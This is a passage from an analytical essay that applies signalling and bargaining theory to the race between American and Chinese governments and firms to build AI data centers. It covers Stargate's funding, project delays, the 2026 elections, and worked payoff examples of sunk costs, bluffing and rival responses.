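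The competitor in this example stays out because the established firm's output pushes down the price. The example does not establish whether one country's computing capacity makes racing less worthwhile for another. It also depends on the firm's capacity having no comparable use elsewhere, since a firm that could sell its equipment at full price could leave the market without losing its investment.

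The option to leave can weaken deterrence even when the equipment has no buyer. *The Effect of Exit on Entry Deterrence*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, points out that most models of this kind assume the established firm will stay in the market. If the firm can avoid some of its fixed costs by shutting down, leaving may be its best choice after a competitor enters. Some deterrence strategies then stop working altogether, though others work better. The owner of a data center can also save money by stopping, because it no longer has to buy new chips to stay at the frontier. Suppose those purchases used up 25 of the 50 that the capacity returns. Racing on would then be worth −30 + 25 = −5, and the state would slow down after all.

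### Mobilization as a model for building

The closest model in international politics is about armies. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilizing troops sinks costs and ties hands at the same time. The money is gone whatever happens, but the troops improve the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. He found it hard to think of a military measure that was a pure sunk cost. Fearon had acknowledged in a footnote that spending on arms should improve the odds of victory, but left this out of his analysis.

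In Slantchev's model, one state holds a territory that another may want. The holder decides how much to spend on defense. The challenger sees the spending and either drops the matter or mobilizes forces of its own. The holder can then give in or resist, and if it resists, the challenger backs down or attacks.

In one of his examples, the territory is worth 0.6 to the holder and 0.5 to the challenger, and both know this. Even the best possible war would leave the holder with −0.02 after paying for its forces, while giving up the territory at the start would leave it with 0. The holder therefore looks unresolved, and a rival might expect it to yield. Instead, it spends 0.37 on its forces. If the challenger then presses on, the holder will fight, because giving in would leave it with −0.37 and fighting with about −0.05. The challenger sees that a war would go badly and backs down, so the holder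 keeps the territory and ends up with 0.6 − 0.37 = 0.23.

The holder fights because it has already paid for its army, so the remaining cost of the war is small compared with what it can win. The 0.37 it spent is lost either way and gives it no reason to fight. This reasoning is a sound version of the claim that a country has "invested too much to stop". A government might reject an AI race if it had to pay for all the data centers first, but carry on once they were built, because it would then compare only the remaining costs with the remaining gains. The argument is strongest just after construction, before the chips need replacing.

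The outcome is worse if the holder does not know how much the challenger values the territory. Suppose that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The holder then spends 0.25, and one of three things happens, depending on the challenger's value.

- Below 0.36, the challenger drops the matter.
- At 0.55 or above, it mobilizes so heavily that the holder gives in.
- In between, it mobilizes less, and the two go to war.

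The chance of war is 19 percent at the start and rises to 30 percent once the challenger has mobilized. A challenger with a value of 0.5, who would have backed down when facing 0.37, now fights. The holder has spent enough to commit itself but too little to make this challenger give up. Neither side is bluffing, and both know this by the time they fight. Two countries could build their way into an AI race in the same way, each correctly believing that the other would not stop.

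Slantchev also found that some states can bluff successfully, which never happens in Fearon's models. When fighting is expensive for the challenger, the holder spends only 0.07 on defense, and any challenger that values the territory at 0.33 or more mobilizes and gets it. About 13 percent of the challengers that mobilize would have backed down if the holder had resisted, but the holder gives in because the other 87 percent would have attacked.

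The difference comes from what an honest sender expects to lose by signaling. In Fearon's account of tied hands, a resolved leader can make the penalty for breaking a promise too large for any bluffer to risk, because he never expects to incur it. An army costs money from the first day, so even a resolved state limits how much it builds, and a bluffer may be able to afford the same amount. Data centers also cost money from the first day, so a bluffer can pass as resolved in a model of building them too.

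In Slantchev's model, states can make credible threats by mobilizing, even though they have no voters to punish leaders who back down. Many scholars have thought that such voters make democracies better at signalling resolve. If construction works like mobilization, Beijing can use it to show resolve just as Washington can, and does not have to rely on promises that its public has little power to enforce.

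### Why a binding signal pays more and risks more

The signalling example can show why Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, but run a greater risk of war. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the rival is stubborn and will keep racing whatever the state does. Otherwise, the rival slows down when it expects the state to race.

With tied hands, the state publicly promises to keep racing and loses 40 if it breaks the promise. Facing a stubborn rival, an unresolved state would get −30 by racing and −40 by backing down, so it races. Its promise is therefore as credible as a resolved state's, and any rival that is not stubborn slows down, which happens three times in four. Both types make the promise. A resolved state gets 100 if the rival slows down and 20 otherwise, an average of 80, while an unresolved state gets 60 or −30, an average of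 37.5.

With a pure sunk cost, the unresolved state would still back down if the rival turned out to be stubborn. Building would bring it an average of 45 before costs, so it won't build if the price is higher than that. A resolved state is willing to pay up to 60. If the price is 50, only the resolved state builds, and it ends up with 80 − 50 = 30.

| | Tied hands | Sunk cost of 50 |
|---|---|---|
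| Average payoff, resolved state | 80 | 30 |
| Average payoff, unresolved state | 37.5 | 0 |
| Chance that both countries race, resolved state | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that both countries race, unresolved state | 25% | 0% |

If the two types are equally common, tying hands raises the state's average payoff from 15 to almost 59. It also doubles the overall chance that both countries race, from 12.5 to 25 percent. All the extra risk comes from unresolved states, which would have slowed down when facing a stubborn rival if they had not bound themselves. Nobody bluffs in either case, because every state that sends the signal races if the rival does.

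A data center that earns a return only while its owner keeps racing costs more than a promise, so the owner does not get the full advantage of tied hands. But it can still lock a state that lacks resolve into a race it would have preferred to leave. People who hope both countries will slow down therefore have more reason to worry about a buildout that binds its owner than about one that only wastes money.

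Governments may not want to be bound at all. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues from the record of Cold War crises that leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they make commitments that leave them a way out. He rejects Schelling's view that alliance treaties and small garrisons abroad worked by leaving the United States little choice but to fight. The financing of the buildouts fits Reiter's account fairly well, since Washington has left most of the contracts to companies and Beijing's plan was still a draft in June 2026.

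Still, the leaders Reiter describes are careful because the wrong war could destroy their country. An unwanted AI race looks much less frightening when a government is approving a power plant or a bond issue, and a state might commit itself through many such decisions without ever choosing to.

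## The view that the announcements are bluff

Most of the sum in an announcement is only a promise on the day it is made, so a rival that treats it as money already spent credits the sponsors with a cost they may never bear. Stargate faced this doubt within hours of its launch.

### Did Stargate have the money?

At the White House in January 2025, Stargate's partners promised to begin investing $100 billion immediately. That night, Elon Musk wrote on X that they did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured "well under $10B". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site, where work was already under way.

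Musk and Altman both had reasons to make their claims whether or not they were true. Musk owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, while Altman needed investors to believe in the project. Altman's invitation to visit the Abilene site was better evidence than his denial, because anyone could check whether the site existed. But one site didn't prove that the partners had the remaining hundreds of billions of dollars, so Altman may have been right about the site and Musk about the rest of the funding.

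ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of a Datacenter Knowledge article, reported after eighteen months that the Abilene campus's first buildings had opened much sooner than comparable ones at the big cloud companies. OpenAI and Oracle had meanwhile trimmed a planned expansion there, because financing was difficult and they had revised their demand forecasts. Microsoft was to use additional facilities on the same site. The change of tenant makes little difference to a rival that counts American computers, but it matters more to one that wants to know how far it can trust OpenAI's plans.

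By the end of 2026 OpenAI was finding it harder to raise money. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), summarizing *Financial Times* reporting, says that in September the company sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December 1 it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the company would burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The new round would cover about half of the 2027 shortfall. OpenAI was not out of money, having raised $122 billion earlier in the year, but its long-term promises depend on investors who can change their minds.

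SB Energy, which is to build OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio, has a larger funding gap. According to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*, another summary of *Financial Times* reporting, the company has not yet completed a single data center and needs $174 billion in capital to meet its commitments. That is about three and a half times the $50 billion valuation it had considered for a public offering, which it has since postponed. According to *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*, a separate report that Reuters could not verify, lenders were discussing an interest rate in the high teens for one SB Energy site. Lenders who charge such rates think there is a serious chance that they won't be repaid, and the Chinese government has no obvious reason to be more confident than they are.

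Altman himself has warned against adding up the industry's plans. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that he worries several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other buyers.

### What has failed to arrive

The *Financial Times* investigation of October 2026 gathered several estimates of how much planned construction was in trouble. The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* adds one from Goldman Sachs, though the estimates measure different things.

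| Estimate | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **RegLayer, a regulatory intelligence firm: at least 47** | Large US projects that ran late, lost their sponsors or failed to get approval in 2026 | How many were merely late, and how many others went ahead |
| **Bernstein: about 35%** | Share of the planned US pipeline that its analysts consider credible | Which projects will fail, and why |
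| **Goldman Sachs: about 50%** | Share of planned capacity that may arrive in the near term | Whether the rest will arrive later |
| ***Financial Times*: more than 1,000** | US communities that tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026 | How many succeeded |

RegLayer looked only at the largest projects and calls its count conservative. But it counts a project that opens six months late the same as one that never opens, so the count is a poor guide to lost capacity. Bernstein's and Goldman Sachs's figures are forecasts. Both can be right, because some of what Goldman expects to miss its date may still get built.

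If Bernstein is right, developers have announced almost three times as much as they are likely to build. Few of them can have been trying to fool Beijing. According to a Bloomberg columnist cited in The Week, first-time developers are behind almost half of the American pipeline. A newcomer has to look big to lenders, power companies and customers before it can build anything. Its exaggeration is meant for them, but a rival government should still discount the total.

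Project Jupiter, a Stargate data center in New Mexico, is one of the most prominent troubled projects. Oracle issued a *force majeure* notice for it after state regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve the site. Such a notice invokes a contract clause that excuses a company from obligations it cannot meet for reasons beyond its control. The Week quotes the trade publication Utility Dive as saying that Oracle wanted to "protect itself financially from the delay or cancellation" of the project. But 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, a Korean summary of the *Financial Times* reporting, says Oracle kept to the original opening date while warning its partners that power might be late.

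The notice shows how a commitment can be weaker than it looks. A penalty for late delivery commits a company to its schedule, but a force majeure clause removes the penalty in some of the cases where the company is most likely to be late. Some leases also let customers cancel if the developer misses its deadline, and Anthropic can leave a $45 billion agreement with the British company Nscale if Nscale fails to arrange its financing or deliver on time. Even an unintended delay can therefore let a customer reconsider without penalty.

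These counts of failures in the United States do not make Beijing's announcements more credible than American ones. An American developer often loses a permit at a public hearing, and a listed company has to tell its shareholders about a serious setback. A state-owned Chinese company can probably shrink a project with less publicity, so a short list of known failures would be weak evidence that Chinese plans are reliable. The $295 billion draft plan had no official schedule against which to measure delays.

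### Local bans and the 2026 elections

Opposition to data centers was already slowing approvals before the November 3, 2026, elections. In May, a Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans opposed building them in their own community, according to Straight Arrow News' *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, enacted a yearlong moratorium, the first by any state leader. In September, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped new permits until the state's grid operator had audited existing applications. The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* estimates that his order put almost a fifth of the country's 253-gigawatt pipeline at risk of delay.

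Democrats then won both houses of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from the Republicans. These five states have 37 percent of planned American capacity, and Texas alone has 22.8 percent, according to Cleanview data in The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). The new governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio had all promised to pause construction or approvals. Doan, Ford and Eckhouse's *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* estimates that half of proposed additions could face stricter scrutiny, a figure that includes other states where Democrats won, such as Pennsylvania.

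Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centers that day and favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election website Ballotpedia. Only five of the 40 results were full bans, while twelve were partial bans and three were six-month moratoriums. Nine had no legal force, including seven in which voters declined to express support for data centers. Each measure covered only its own locality, and developers can often build somewhere else.

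Campaign promises are also announcements, and they warrant the same skepticism as those of data center developers. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, does not take office until January 19, 2027. She has promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes new rules on matters such as household electricity bills and tax breaks, so the length of any pause depends partly on the legislature. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected tighter rules to raise costs in Texas more than they reduce construction. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, expected delays across the country but thought that only about 10 percent of planned data centers "will not happen now".

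Delay could still be substantial. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research estimated that Hinojosa's victory put about 13 gigawatts of projects in Texas at immediate risk. He expects projects that already have power, permits and steel to continue, and those with power but no environmental permit to slip by 12 to 18 months. He expects projects with neither to move to another state or be cancelled. The distinction is as useful to a foreign observer as to an investor, because the announced projects that a sponsor can abandon with the least loss are also the ones that a new governor can stop most easily.

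OpenAI's response was mixed. Three days after the vote, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that the company was discussing whether to revise its expectations of capacity for 2027, but did not report a decision. On the same day, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the American expansion would go ahead, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. Friar was raising money and would have wanted to sound confident whatever the company's plans were. As concessions to local communities, OpenAI promised to stop using secrecy agreements with public officials and to show residents its construction plans. These changes will make future sites harder to exaggerate, because more people will be able to check them.

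### When a bluff can work

A leader bluffs about a race by signaling that they will keep going while privately intending to stop if the rival doesn't give way. Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model, but some do so successfully in Slantchev's model of mobilization. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) limits how large an audience cost a leader can create, and finds that bluffing also occurs when that limit is too low.

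In one of their numerical examples, with payoffs multiplied by 100, an unresolved state gains 80 if its rival slows down and loses 102 if both keep racing. If the state slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets 0, or −60 if it had publicly promised never to slow down. That loss of 60 is the largest penalty its political system can impose for breaking the promise. Two thirds of possible rivals would slow down if they were certain that the state was resolved, and the rest would race regardless.

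Suppose rivals believe every promise. An unresolved state that bluffs gets 80 two times in three and −60 the rest of the time, an average of about 33. This is better than 0, so every unresolved state would bluff, and rivals would then stop believing every promise. As rivals become more suspicious, fewer of them slow down, and bluffing gains nothing on average once the chance of success falls to three in seven, or 43 percent. If the two types are equally common, unresolved states bluff two times in nine in equilibrium. A rival that hears the promise should then be 82 percent sure that the state is resolved.

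A promise can be informative even though some states are bluffing. If the rival was already more than 82 percent sure that the state was resolved, every unresolved state bluffs and the rival learns nothing from the promise. Raising the penalty to 102 or more would eliminate bluffing, because an unresolved state that had made the promise would rather race than accept the penalty for breaking it.

Bluffers also make rivals doubt states that mean what they promise. In this example, a rival keeps racing against a resolved state 57 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if it were sure of that state's resolve. The next table shows the overall chance that both countries race.

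| How states signal | Do unresolved states bluff? | Chance that both countries race |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost large enough to separate the types | No | 17% |
| Promise with a penalty of 60 | Sometimes | 29% |
| Promise with a penalty of 102 or more | No, they are bound to race | 33% |

A small penalty for breaking a promise raises the risk of a race because rivals test promises that turn out to be genuine, and a large penalty raises it because even states that lacked resolve have committed themselves. A government in Beijing that suspects Washington of bluffing should worry about the small-penalty case, since it could be right that some American promises are empty and still start a race by testing a genuine one.

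Sawada and colleagues note that there is little evidence that audience costs are usually large enough to bind leaders. The 2026 elections suggest that these costs would be small for broken promises about construction in particular. Voters who have just supported limits on data centers are unlikely to punish a president if fewer are built than he promised. They might still punish him for an agreement with China that looked like surrender. A promise never to let China win could therefore bind him more than a promise to build 10 gigawatts, although the second sounds more precise.

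The paper's strangest result concerns states that commit in advance to how they will signal. Suppose a government passes a law before it knows how resolved it will be in some future contest. The law sets what the government must visibly spend if it turns out to be resolved and what it must spend if it doesn't. The rival knows the law, and nobody can change it later. The expense no longer has to be large enough to deter an unresolved government from posing as a resolved one, because the law forbids that. The rival only has to be able to tell the two cases apart, so the cheapest law requires spending nothing in one case and the smallest visible amount in the other.

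It then makes sense to assign the expense to whichever type is less likely. Suppose the smallest visible expense is 10 and there is an 80 percent chance that the government will be resolved. The average cost is 8 if the resolved type has to spend but only 2 if the unresolved type does, and the rival learns just as much either way. Under the cheaper law, spending shows that the government *lacks* resolve. Without any law, a resolved state in this example would have to spend about 53 to prove its resolve.

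The idea has some precedent. Sawada and colleagues point to America's DEFCON system, which ties levels of military threat to prearranged, costly steps that other countries can observe. They suggest that laws or automated systems could make such rules hard to break. But neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have such a rule for data centers, so a rival has no reason to read construction backwards.

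### Falling short without bluffing

The best reply to the view that the announcements are bluff is that most of the evidence concerns obstacles to building. Regulators blocked Oracle's pipeline, and gas turbines and skilled workers are scarce. A state that fully intended to win the race would face the same obstacles, and might face more of them because it would try to build faster.

Suppose large projects run late 50 percent of the time when a state is resolved and 70 percent of the time when it is not. A rival that initially thought the state was as likely to be resolved as not should lower its estimate of resolve from 50 to about 42 percent when it sees a delay. If the rival can see that a regulator caused the delay, and would have done so whether or not the state was resolved, it shouldn't lower its estimate at all. Sponsors know this and will blame regulators when they can. Oracle's explanation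 is easier to believe than most because the decision on the pipeline was public, whereas a sponsor that cites "financing difficulties" may be concealing a loss of interest.

A project can fall far short of its announced size and still be enormous. Thirty-five percent of OpenAI's 10 gigawatts would be 3.5 gigawatts, more than four times what Abilene could draw in November 2026. If Bernstein's estimate applied to the whole 253-gigawatt pipeline, about 89 gigawatts would be built. That is more than five times the combined capacity of the 99 large sites on Epoch AI's list, though the pipeline also includes data centers for ordinary computing. American capacity under construction rose by 48 percent between December and June, according to figures from the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield cited in The National. After the elections, Google announced a $17 billion data center in Wyoming.

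These facts refute the claim that nothing real lies behind the announcements. They are less useful for judging whether the state would keep racing, because a government with a great deal of computing capacity might still welcome a truce. Observers also can't always separate obstacles from resolve. A gas turbine can arrive late without anyone in government changing their mind, but when voters elect governors who promise to stop construction, the obstacle is part of the country's political will, even if the president's views haven't changed. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties distancing themselves from projects that their own leaders had courted. A rival trying to predict American policy over ten years would need to take this into account.

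A rival can learn more by watching what sponsors do when an obstacle gives them an excuse to leave. When the developer Cipher needed more time to finish a Texas data center meant to serve Anthropic, it had to renegotiate its lease with Anthropic's partner Fluidstack. Fluidstack agreed to wait, but Cipher had to cover the first $359 million of cost overruns. A customer that had lost interest would probably have used the delay to get out.

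Governments will face similar choices. Amy Acton, the governor-elect of Ohio, wants an immediate moratorium on data centers that do not meet a list of conditions, and the Pike County campus is in Ohio. If the Trump administration fought to exempt the campus, which is partly on federal land, it would anger many of the voters who just elected her. An administration that was only pretending to care about the race would be less willing to anger them. If it let the campus wait, Beijing would have some evidence that Washington cares more about pleasing those voters than about building quickly.

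## The view that commercial building says little about a state

OpenAI plans to pay the rent on its Ohio campus out of revenue and investors' money, so it must expect customers to buy the computing. Most other American data centers also depend on customers, and few are built by the government. A builder that gets its money back has given up very little. Its spending shows how much demand it expects, which may have little to do with whether Washington would keep racing.

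### What ordinary sales do to the signal

In the earlier signaling example, only a resolved state would pay 70 for a data center to convince its rival to slow down. If the rival slowed down, a resolved state's payoff rose by 80 (from 20 to 100), but an unresolved state's rose by only 60 (from 0 to 60). The 70 was the cost after subtracting any income from customers.

Now suppose 70 is the whole construction bill, and ordinary customers will pay back 50 of it whether or not the state keeps racing. An unresolved state that builds and convinces its rival gets 60 − 70 + 50 = 40, compared with 0 if it doesn't build. A resolved state gets 100 − 70 + 50 = 80, compared with 20. Both types have reason to build, so a rival that sees the data center learns nothing about which type it faces.

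The loss after sales would again have to be between 60 and 80 to separate the types, so construction would have to cost between 110 and 130. Every extra 10 that customers pay raises both limits on the construction cost by 10.

The same range of 110 to 130 applied when the data center earned its 50 only while the state kept racing. In that case, the income gave an unresolved state a reason to race once it had built. Here the state collects the 50 whether it races or slows down, and this kind of commercial capacity neither reveals nor creates resolve. If the rival proves stubborn, the unresolved state gets −30 − 70 + 50 = −50 by racing and 0 − 70 + 50 = −20 by slowing down, so it slows down, as it would have without the data center.

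If sales bring in 75, the site makes a profit of 5, and a company will build it even if no rival is watching.

Even so, a private investment can reflect a forecast of government policy. Suppose a site costs a company 70 and would earn 90 if frontier development continues at full speed, but only 50 if the government slows it. A company that cares only about average profit builds if it thinks the chance of full speed is at least 50 percent. An official in Beijing who knows these figures can infer that the company does not expect a slowdown, and the company may understand Washington better than he does. But if the site would earn 75 even after a slowdown, the company would build no matter what it expected Washington to do. Data centers that are hard to use for anything but frontier training are therefore better evidence than general-purpose ones, though only of what investors expect the government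 to do.

### Who is the sender?

In the theory, the sender of a costly signal pays for it. But a company's shareholders and lenders pay for its data center, while the rival wants to know the resolve of a government that may have spent almost nothing. The next table uses invented figures on the same scale as the example, in which the types separate only if the state itself loses between 60 and 80.

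| Data center | Construction bill | Recovered from customers | Loss | Who bears the loss | Do the types of state separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private, many customers** | 70 | 75 | None | Nobody | No |
| **Private, few customers** | 90 | 20 | 70 | Shareholders and lenders | No |
| **State-owned, many customers** | 70 | 50 | 20 | The state | No |
| **State-owned, few customers** | 90 | 20 | 70 | The state | Yes |

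The two sites with few customers lose the same amount, but only the state-owned one is evidence about the state. Private building would therefore not prove Washington's resolve even in a market slump. The president lost nothing when Amazon's shares fell after it confirmed its spending plans for 2026, though its managers did show investors how determined they were.

CSET warns that companies' motives may differ from those of the state where they are headquartered. A private data center that pays for itself need not cost the state anything or limit its later decisions.

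A government decides whether companies can build, but it can permit construction now and still restrict frontier training later. Suppose a resolved government would always permit a particular site, and an unresolved one would permit it 90 percent of the time because it also wants jobs and tax revenue. A rival that initially put the chance that the government is resolved at 50 percent should raise it only to about 53 percent after seeing the permit.

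In China, the state owns some of the builders and may provide much of the money, so spending there could be better evidence of the state's resolve even if the total is smaller. State ownership alone does not show resolve, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much the government expected to lose when it decided to build.

Public investment may also put more than money at risk. *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (Xiao, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Columbia University, models how governments balance investment in strategic technologies against the risk that foreign countries will restrict access to what they need. A state that invests openly might lose foreign chips or equipment, and its willingness to take that risk would strengthen the signal. But a government that expects to lose foreign supplies anyway has a reason to invest at home even if it doesn't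 want to race.

### Learning from something nobody sent

A rival can learn from a data center even if nobody built it to send a message. The American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished *signals*, which people send to influence what others think of them, from *indices*, which observers trust because they are hard to fake. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000), Jervis built on Schelling's work on bargaining and the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of how people present themselves in daily life. Snyder describes signals as "on the cheap" and indices as "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake".

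In Jervis's terms, a dinner guest who says the meal was delicious is sending a signal, while her empty plate is closer to an index. A polite guest might clear her plate even if she disliked the meal, and Jervis also studied how people manipulate indices. Snyder equates Jervis's signals with what scholars now call cheap talk, and his indices with what they now call costly signals.

A working private data center is a good index of computing capacity, because its owner cannot easily fake the chips or the power supply. It is also a reasonable index of the demand its owner expected. It is an index of the government's resolve only if private building and public resolve tend to occur together, and observers may disagree about whether they do.

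The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo gives an example of such a disagreement in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). Some officials believe that leaders start foreign conflicts to distract people from trouble at home, so they treat social unrest in a rival country as an index of aggressive plans, and one that the rival is unlikely to manipulate. Colleagues who don't accept the theory draw no such conclusion from the unrest. Similarly, an official in Beijing who thinks that large companies control American policy would see their data centers as evidence that Washington will not slow down, while a colleague who thinks presidents can and do overrule companies would find the buildings much less informative.

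Observers may also apply the commercial explanation selectively. Yarhi-Milo expects officials who already distrust an adversary to focus more on costly actions that look hostile, and to attribute costly reassuring actions to economic or domestic interests. Such an official might attribute a new American data center to national policy and a cancelled one to high interest rates or local opposition. Each explanation could be correct, but an official who always chose them this way would become more convinced of American resolve whatever the companies did.

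China's $295 billion draft plan is hard to classify because the press learned of it from unnamed people. If officials arranged the leak, it was a signal that was easy to send. If somebody leaked a genuine draft without permission, it was closer to an index, since its drafters probably did not write it to impress Americans. A foreign reader usually cannot tell which happened.

### Announcements for other audiences

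An announcement is a signal in Jervis's sense, but it is rarely meant mainly for a foreign government. Investors want to hear that the project will make money, and voters want jobs without higher electricity bills. Chip and turbine suppliers won't expand their factories unless they expect years of orders. Allies may hope for contracts or access to computing, although a promise never to slow down could worry those that favor more caution. Even talk of beating China may be aimed at officials in Washington, since a company that wants a quick permit has good reason to call its project a matter of national security.

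Reassuring these audiences often weakens the signal to a rival. If sponsors persuade investors that a data center will pay for itself, Beijing has no reason to see it as a sacrifice. The Energy Department's assurance that the Ohio project will pay for its own power plants and lines has the same effect, because it suggests that the government is giving up very little.

CSET thinks that public officials and business leaders can make AI commitments more credible by giving compatible messages. Compatible messages would help most if one side had something to lose by agreeing. When a president wants credit for new investment and a company wants permits, both will praise the project whether or not the government is resolved.

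CSET also notes that a signal can be costly by accident. Its example is American advocacy of "democratic AI", which may alienate partners that don't share those values. If a sender did not foresee the harm to itself, it did not choose to accept that harm, so the harm is no evidence of its resolve. For example, if a politician supported a data center in 2025 without expecting the backlash of 2026, the votes he lost over it don't show that he was determined. Supporting another one now would be better evidence, because he knows he could lose votes.

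### When rivals treat companies as arms of the state

Officials in Beijing may not distinguish between American companies and the American state as carefully as the theory does. Patell and Guest offer three reasons why a rival might link them. First, the US government can buy important capabilities from companies that remain independent. In 2025 it announced military AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, it may become more closely involved with these companies in future. Third, even if the links stay weak, adversaries may wrongly believe they are strong.

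Xiao's thesis on the Chinese military's response to AlphaGo contains the best evidence for this last possibility. AlphaGo was the program with which DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, mastered the board game Go in 2016. Xiao assembled more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and used the *synthetic control* method, which combines unaffected comparison cases to estimate what would have happened without an event. AlphaGo led to a significant increase in the Chinese military's publications on AI, and Xiao's reading of the texts confirmed that the writers had used DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American AI power.

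The response extended beyond military journals. According to the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, concern about the Western superiority in AI that AlphaGo had demonstrated contributed to the Chinese government's decision to give AI strong state support. A company's product influenced a rival government without the American government having to spend anything.

But the Chinese authors used AlphaGo to judge what the United States could do, not whether it would agree to slow down. They were also writing about a working program, and a data center under construction may not make the same impression. Some theorists do infer intentions from capabilities. As Yarhi-Milo summarizes their view, a significant change in a state's armaments reveals its ability to fight and hence its intention to do so. But a government chooses its armaments, while companies can build more data centers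 without any change in its policy.

A rival that treats the company and the state as one actor still has to subtract sales income from the amount spent. In the example, the combined actor spends 70, gets 50 back and loses only 20, a loss that an unresolved state would also accept. If the building convinces the rival anyway, the rival has made a mistake that an unresolved state can exploit for free. Treating companies as arms of the state can therefore explain why a rival would believe that commercial building proves resolve, but it does not make the inference sound.

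### What a government can add

Governments speed up permits for data centers, publicly endorse projects and sometimes agree to bear losses. Each of these has some cost, so the view that commercial building reveals little about a state does not apply to everything a government does for a data center. The most informative public acts are those that no company would have paid for and that would make little sense for a government expecting to slow down.

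| Public act | Cost to the government | Why an unresolved government might do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick permits or existing public land** | Usually small | To attract jobs and tax revenue |
| **A president's endorsement** | Embarrassment if the project fails | To take credit for private investment |
| **A subsidy for a site that companies would not build alone** | The subsidy | To help a region or an industry |
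| **A ban on selling chips to the rival** | Lost tax revenue and possible retaliation | To make its own slowdown safer by holding the rival back |
| **Public capacity reserved for frontier training** | Income from the customers it turns away | To keep computing power for military use |
| **A guarantee against losses from a slowdown** | Nothing unless it slows development | To win over a rival it expects to give way |

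Suppose a data center would cost 130 and bring in 60 from ordinary customers. No company would build it alone, because it would lose 70. If the government covers the 70, that is enough in the example to separate the types. A rival should then focus on the subsidy of 70 and largely ignore the other 60, which customers will repay. The American press releases that give a project's total cost do little to show how large the subsidy is.

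Chip bans are harder to interpret. They are clearly not commercial decisions, because domestic chipmakers lose sales. But Xiao argues that states often impose sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage, and attributes American controls on semiconductor exports to China's progress toward technological independence. On this account, the timing of a ban is better evidence of how long it will remain useful than of the government's resolve.

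A loss guarantee, unlike a subsidy, would tie the government's hands. Suppose the government promises to pay a site's owner 40 if its own policy forces the site to stop frontier training. Against a stubborn rival, an unresolved government would then get −30 by racing and −40 by slowing down, so it would race. The reported backing for the Ohio campus, however, comes from Nvidia rather than the Treasury.

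A slump would be a better test of a state's resolve. If companies abandoned half-finished data centers, a government might take over the sites, reserve them for frontier training and keep buying new chips for them. Commercial motives would hardly explain that. But if the government only repaid the banks and sold the buildings to any buyer, it would show only that it was willing to rescue lenders.

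## The view that rivals answer by building faster

If a government took over half-finished data centers in a slump and kept training frontier systems in them, its rival would have good reason to think that it will not slow down. The rival might correctly draw that conclusion and build more because of it. The argument that sunk investment deters a rival assumes that the rival would give way instead.

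### When proof removes the reason to slow down

In a game of chicken, a rival slows down only because a race between two determined states is its worst outcome. A government that thinks second place in AI would be a disaster may regard slowing down alone as even worse than that race. It would then race whatever the other state does, so money the other state spends on proving its resolve is wasted. Game theorists call this situation a *prisoner's dilemma*.

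Proof of resolve does harm if the rival would have been happy to slow down with the state. Suppose the rival gets 4 when both slow down and only 3 when it races alone. Its only reason to slow down is then the hope that the state will too, and proof of resolve removes that hope. This game is a *trust dilemma*, often called a stag hunt.

| Rival's payoff | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
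|---|---|---|---|
| **Both slow down** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Only the rival races** | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Only the state races** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Both race** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **When the rival slows down** | If it thinks the state will probably race | Never | If it thinks the state will probably slow down |

Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the state will race. In chicken, slowing down is worth 3 − *p* to the rival and racing is worth 4 − 3*p*. In the trust dilemma, these values are swapped. When *p* is above one half, the rival therefore does better by slowing down in chicken and by racing in the trust dilemma. If a new data center raises *p* from 40 to 90 percent, it stops a race in chicken but starts one in the trust dilemma, even though the rival reads the signal the same way in both games.

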